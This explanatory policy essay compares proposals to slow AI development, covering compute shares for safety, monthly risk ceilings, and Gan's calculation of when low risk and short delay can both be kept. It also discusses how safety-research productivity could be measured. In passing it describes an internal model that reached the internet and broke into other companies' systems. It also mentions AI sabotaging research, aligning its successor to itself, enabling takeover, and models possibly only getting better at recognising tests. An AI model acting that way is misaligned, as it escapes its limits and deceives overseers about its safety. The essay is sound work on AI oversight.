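The second option leaves at most 5% of computing power for making AI more capable. Safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their results and most of their code. A company that used its safety computing power to improve its models would then reveal the improvements to its rivals. The share required for safety might start at 5% and rise to 25% once the government saw that it was producing safety research. The government would also adjust both shares as measured capabilities changed.

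The nine-month delay has the largest effect when each model greatly speeds up the development of the next. People who doubt this will happen may accept the rule because they expect it to change little. The delay would also postpone when an AI system could sabotage research and align its successor to itself.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run limit on risk would be best. A company could stay within the limit without slowing down, for example by choosing a less efficient but safer design. The limit would also give the company a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. Several groups of outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the risk for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

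Even 1% a month is a very high risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project based its figure on what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. A total risk of about 40%, spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, is roughly 1% a month for each company.

The assessors' estimates would be judgments, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Existing outside assessments, such as METR's, do not give numerical estimates of existential risk. The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover counts as irreversible. If they defined it by an outcome such as a billion deaths, the definition might apply only after governments had lost the power to respond. An earlier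 threshold, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, is more useful but harder to agree on.

IFP would not slow AI development yet. It proposes that experts decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and at what point. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-related harm, or wider use of existing AI. IFP thinks this could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today.

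Such "if-then" rules could appeal both to people who expect AI research to accelerate dangerously, because the rules provide a plan for it, and to people who doubt it will, because they expect the rules never to take effect.

IFP leaves it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to set the thresholds in consultation with companies and outside experts. It also wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power, how often people review AI work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which an internal model reached the internet and broke into other companies' systems.

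A threshold that depends on agreement that it has been crossed may take effect too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI can automate software engineering, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will be able to automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. They all want to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that governments and companies learn how to run a stricter one.

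### Promising both low risk and a short delay

Gan calculates when a government can keep two promises, that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will never fall more than a year behind. The ceiling is a total hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The one-year limit applies at every level of capability, because a rival could overtake at any of them.

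The calculation uses the scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk.

1. Without any safety research, using the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers would have to halve that hazard 5.84 times to bring it down to the ceiling.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, and it were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.94 months. All of them would take 17.2 months.
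4. Development may take at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay.
5. Research therefore has to be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

Below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would leave the final model too dangerous.

Gan also gives a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. Companies spend the first year only on safety research, then follow the original schedule a year late and put all their spare computing power into safety. At the assumed productivity, this halves the hazard 4.08 times in the first year and 5.79 times in the next 18 months, or 9.87 times in total. The policy needs 6.84 halvings, one more than in step 2, because training the final model at full speed is as dangerous as using it. The threshold is therefore 6.84 / 9.87 = 0.69.

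Gan's results leave the question open between 0.57 and 0.69. The true lower limit is higher than 0.57, because the calculation omits the danger of training the final model and the computing power companies need to develop it. The higher figure applies to one policy, and a better one might succeed with less productive research. Nobody has found such a policy or proved that it cannot exist.

The relevant figure for a regulator is the lowest research productivity it cannot rule out. If its best guess is 1 but 0.5 remains possible, it cannot guarantee both promises, because it would have to allow more risk or more delay if research turned out badly. Choosing delay can itself increase risk. When research is half as productive as assumed, enforcing the ceiling in Gan's scenario raises the total risk by 6.6 percentage points, probably mainly because companies spend so many months just below the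 limit.

A monthly ceiling on the hazard also does little by itself to limit the total risk. Thirty months at exactly 0.0492 would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk, 8% at a productivity of 0.69, because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

Better evidence about productivity also reduces how much value customers lose for the sake of safety. Under the policy that works at 0.69, they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, companies could do only safety research for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of the computing power, which would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

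Other uncertainties matter less in this model. If takeoff took 36 months, the two critical figures would fall only to 0.50 and 0.59. They do not change if the full-speed risk is 10% instead of 75%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum productivity would drop from 0.57 to about 0.21, so the size of the risk matters to a regulator who has already chosen a ceiling.

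If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end of takeoff, Gan's policy needs research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. We therefore need to estimate how much of the research will still be useful by then, as well as measure how productive it is on today's models.

### Measuring safety productivity

One could start with a frozen model that sometimes sabotages its work. Researchers would spend a year trying to fix it, and a separate team would measure how often the sabotage still occurred in tests the researchers had never seen. Suppose the initial rate is 4% of tests. If the danger falls in line with the test results, Gan's assumed productivity would reduce that rate to 1.4% in a year. A productivity of 0.69 would reduce it to 2.0%, and 0.57 to 2.2%.

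Reliably telling 2.0% from 2.2% would take tens of thousands of tests. A smaller experiment could still show whether research was about as productive as assumed or achieved almost nothing, which nobody knows yet. The researchers would then apply the methods unchanged to the next generation of models to see how much of the improvement remained.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues already has some of these features, but it tested small models with known faults. The hardest step would still be estimating the chance of catastrophe from the rate of sabotage in tests, because a model that sabotages less often may have become more honest or only better at recognising tests.
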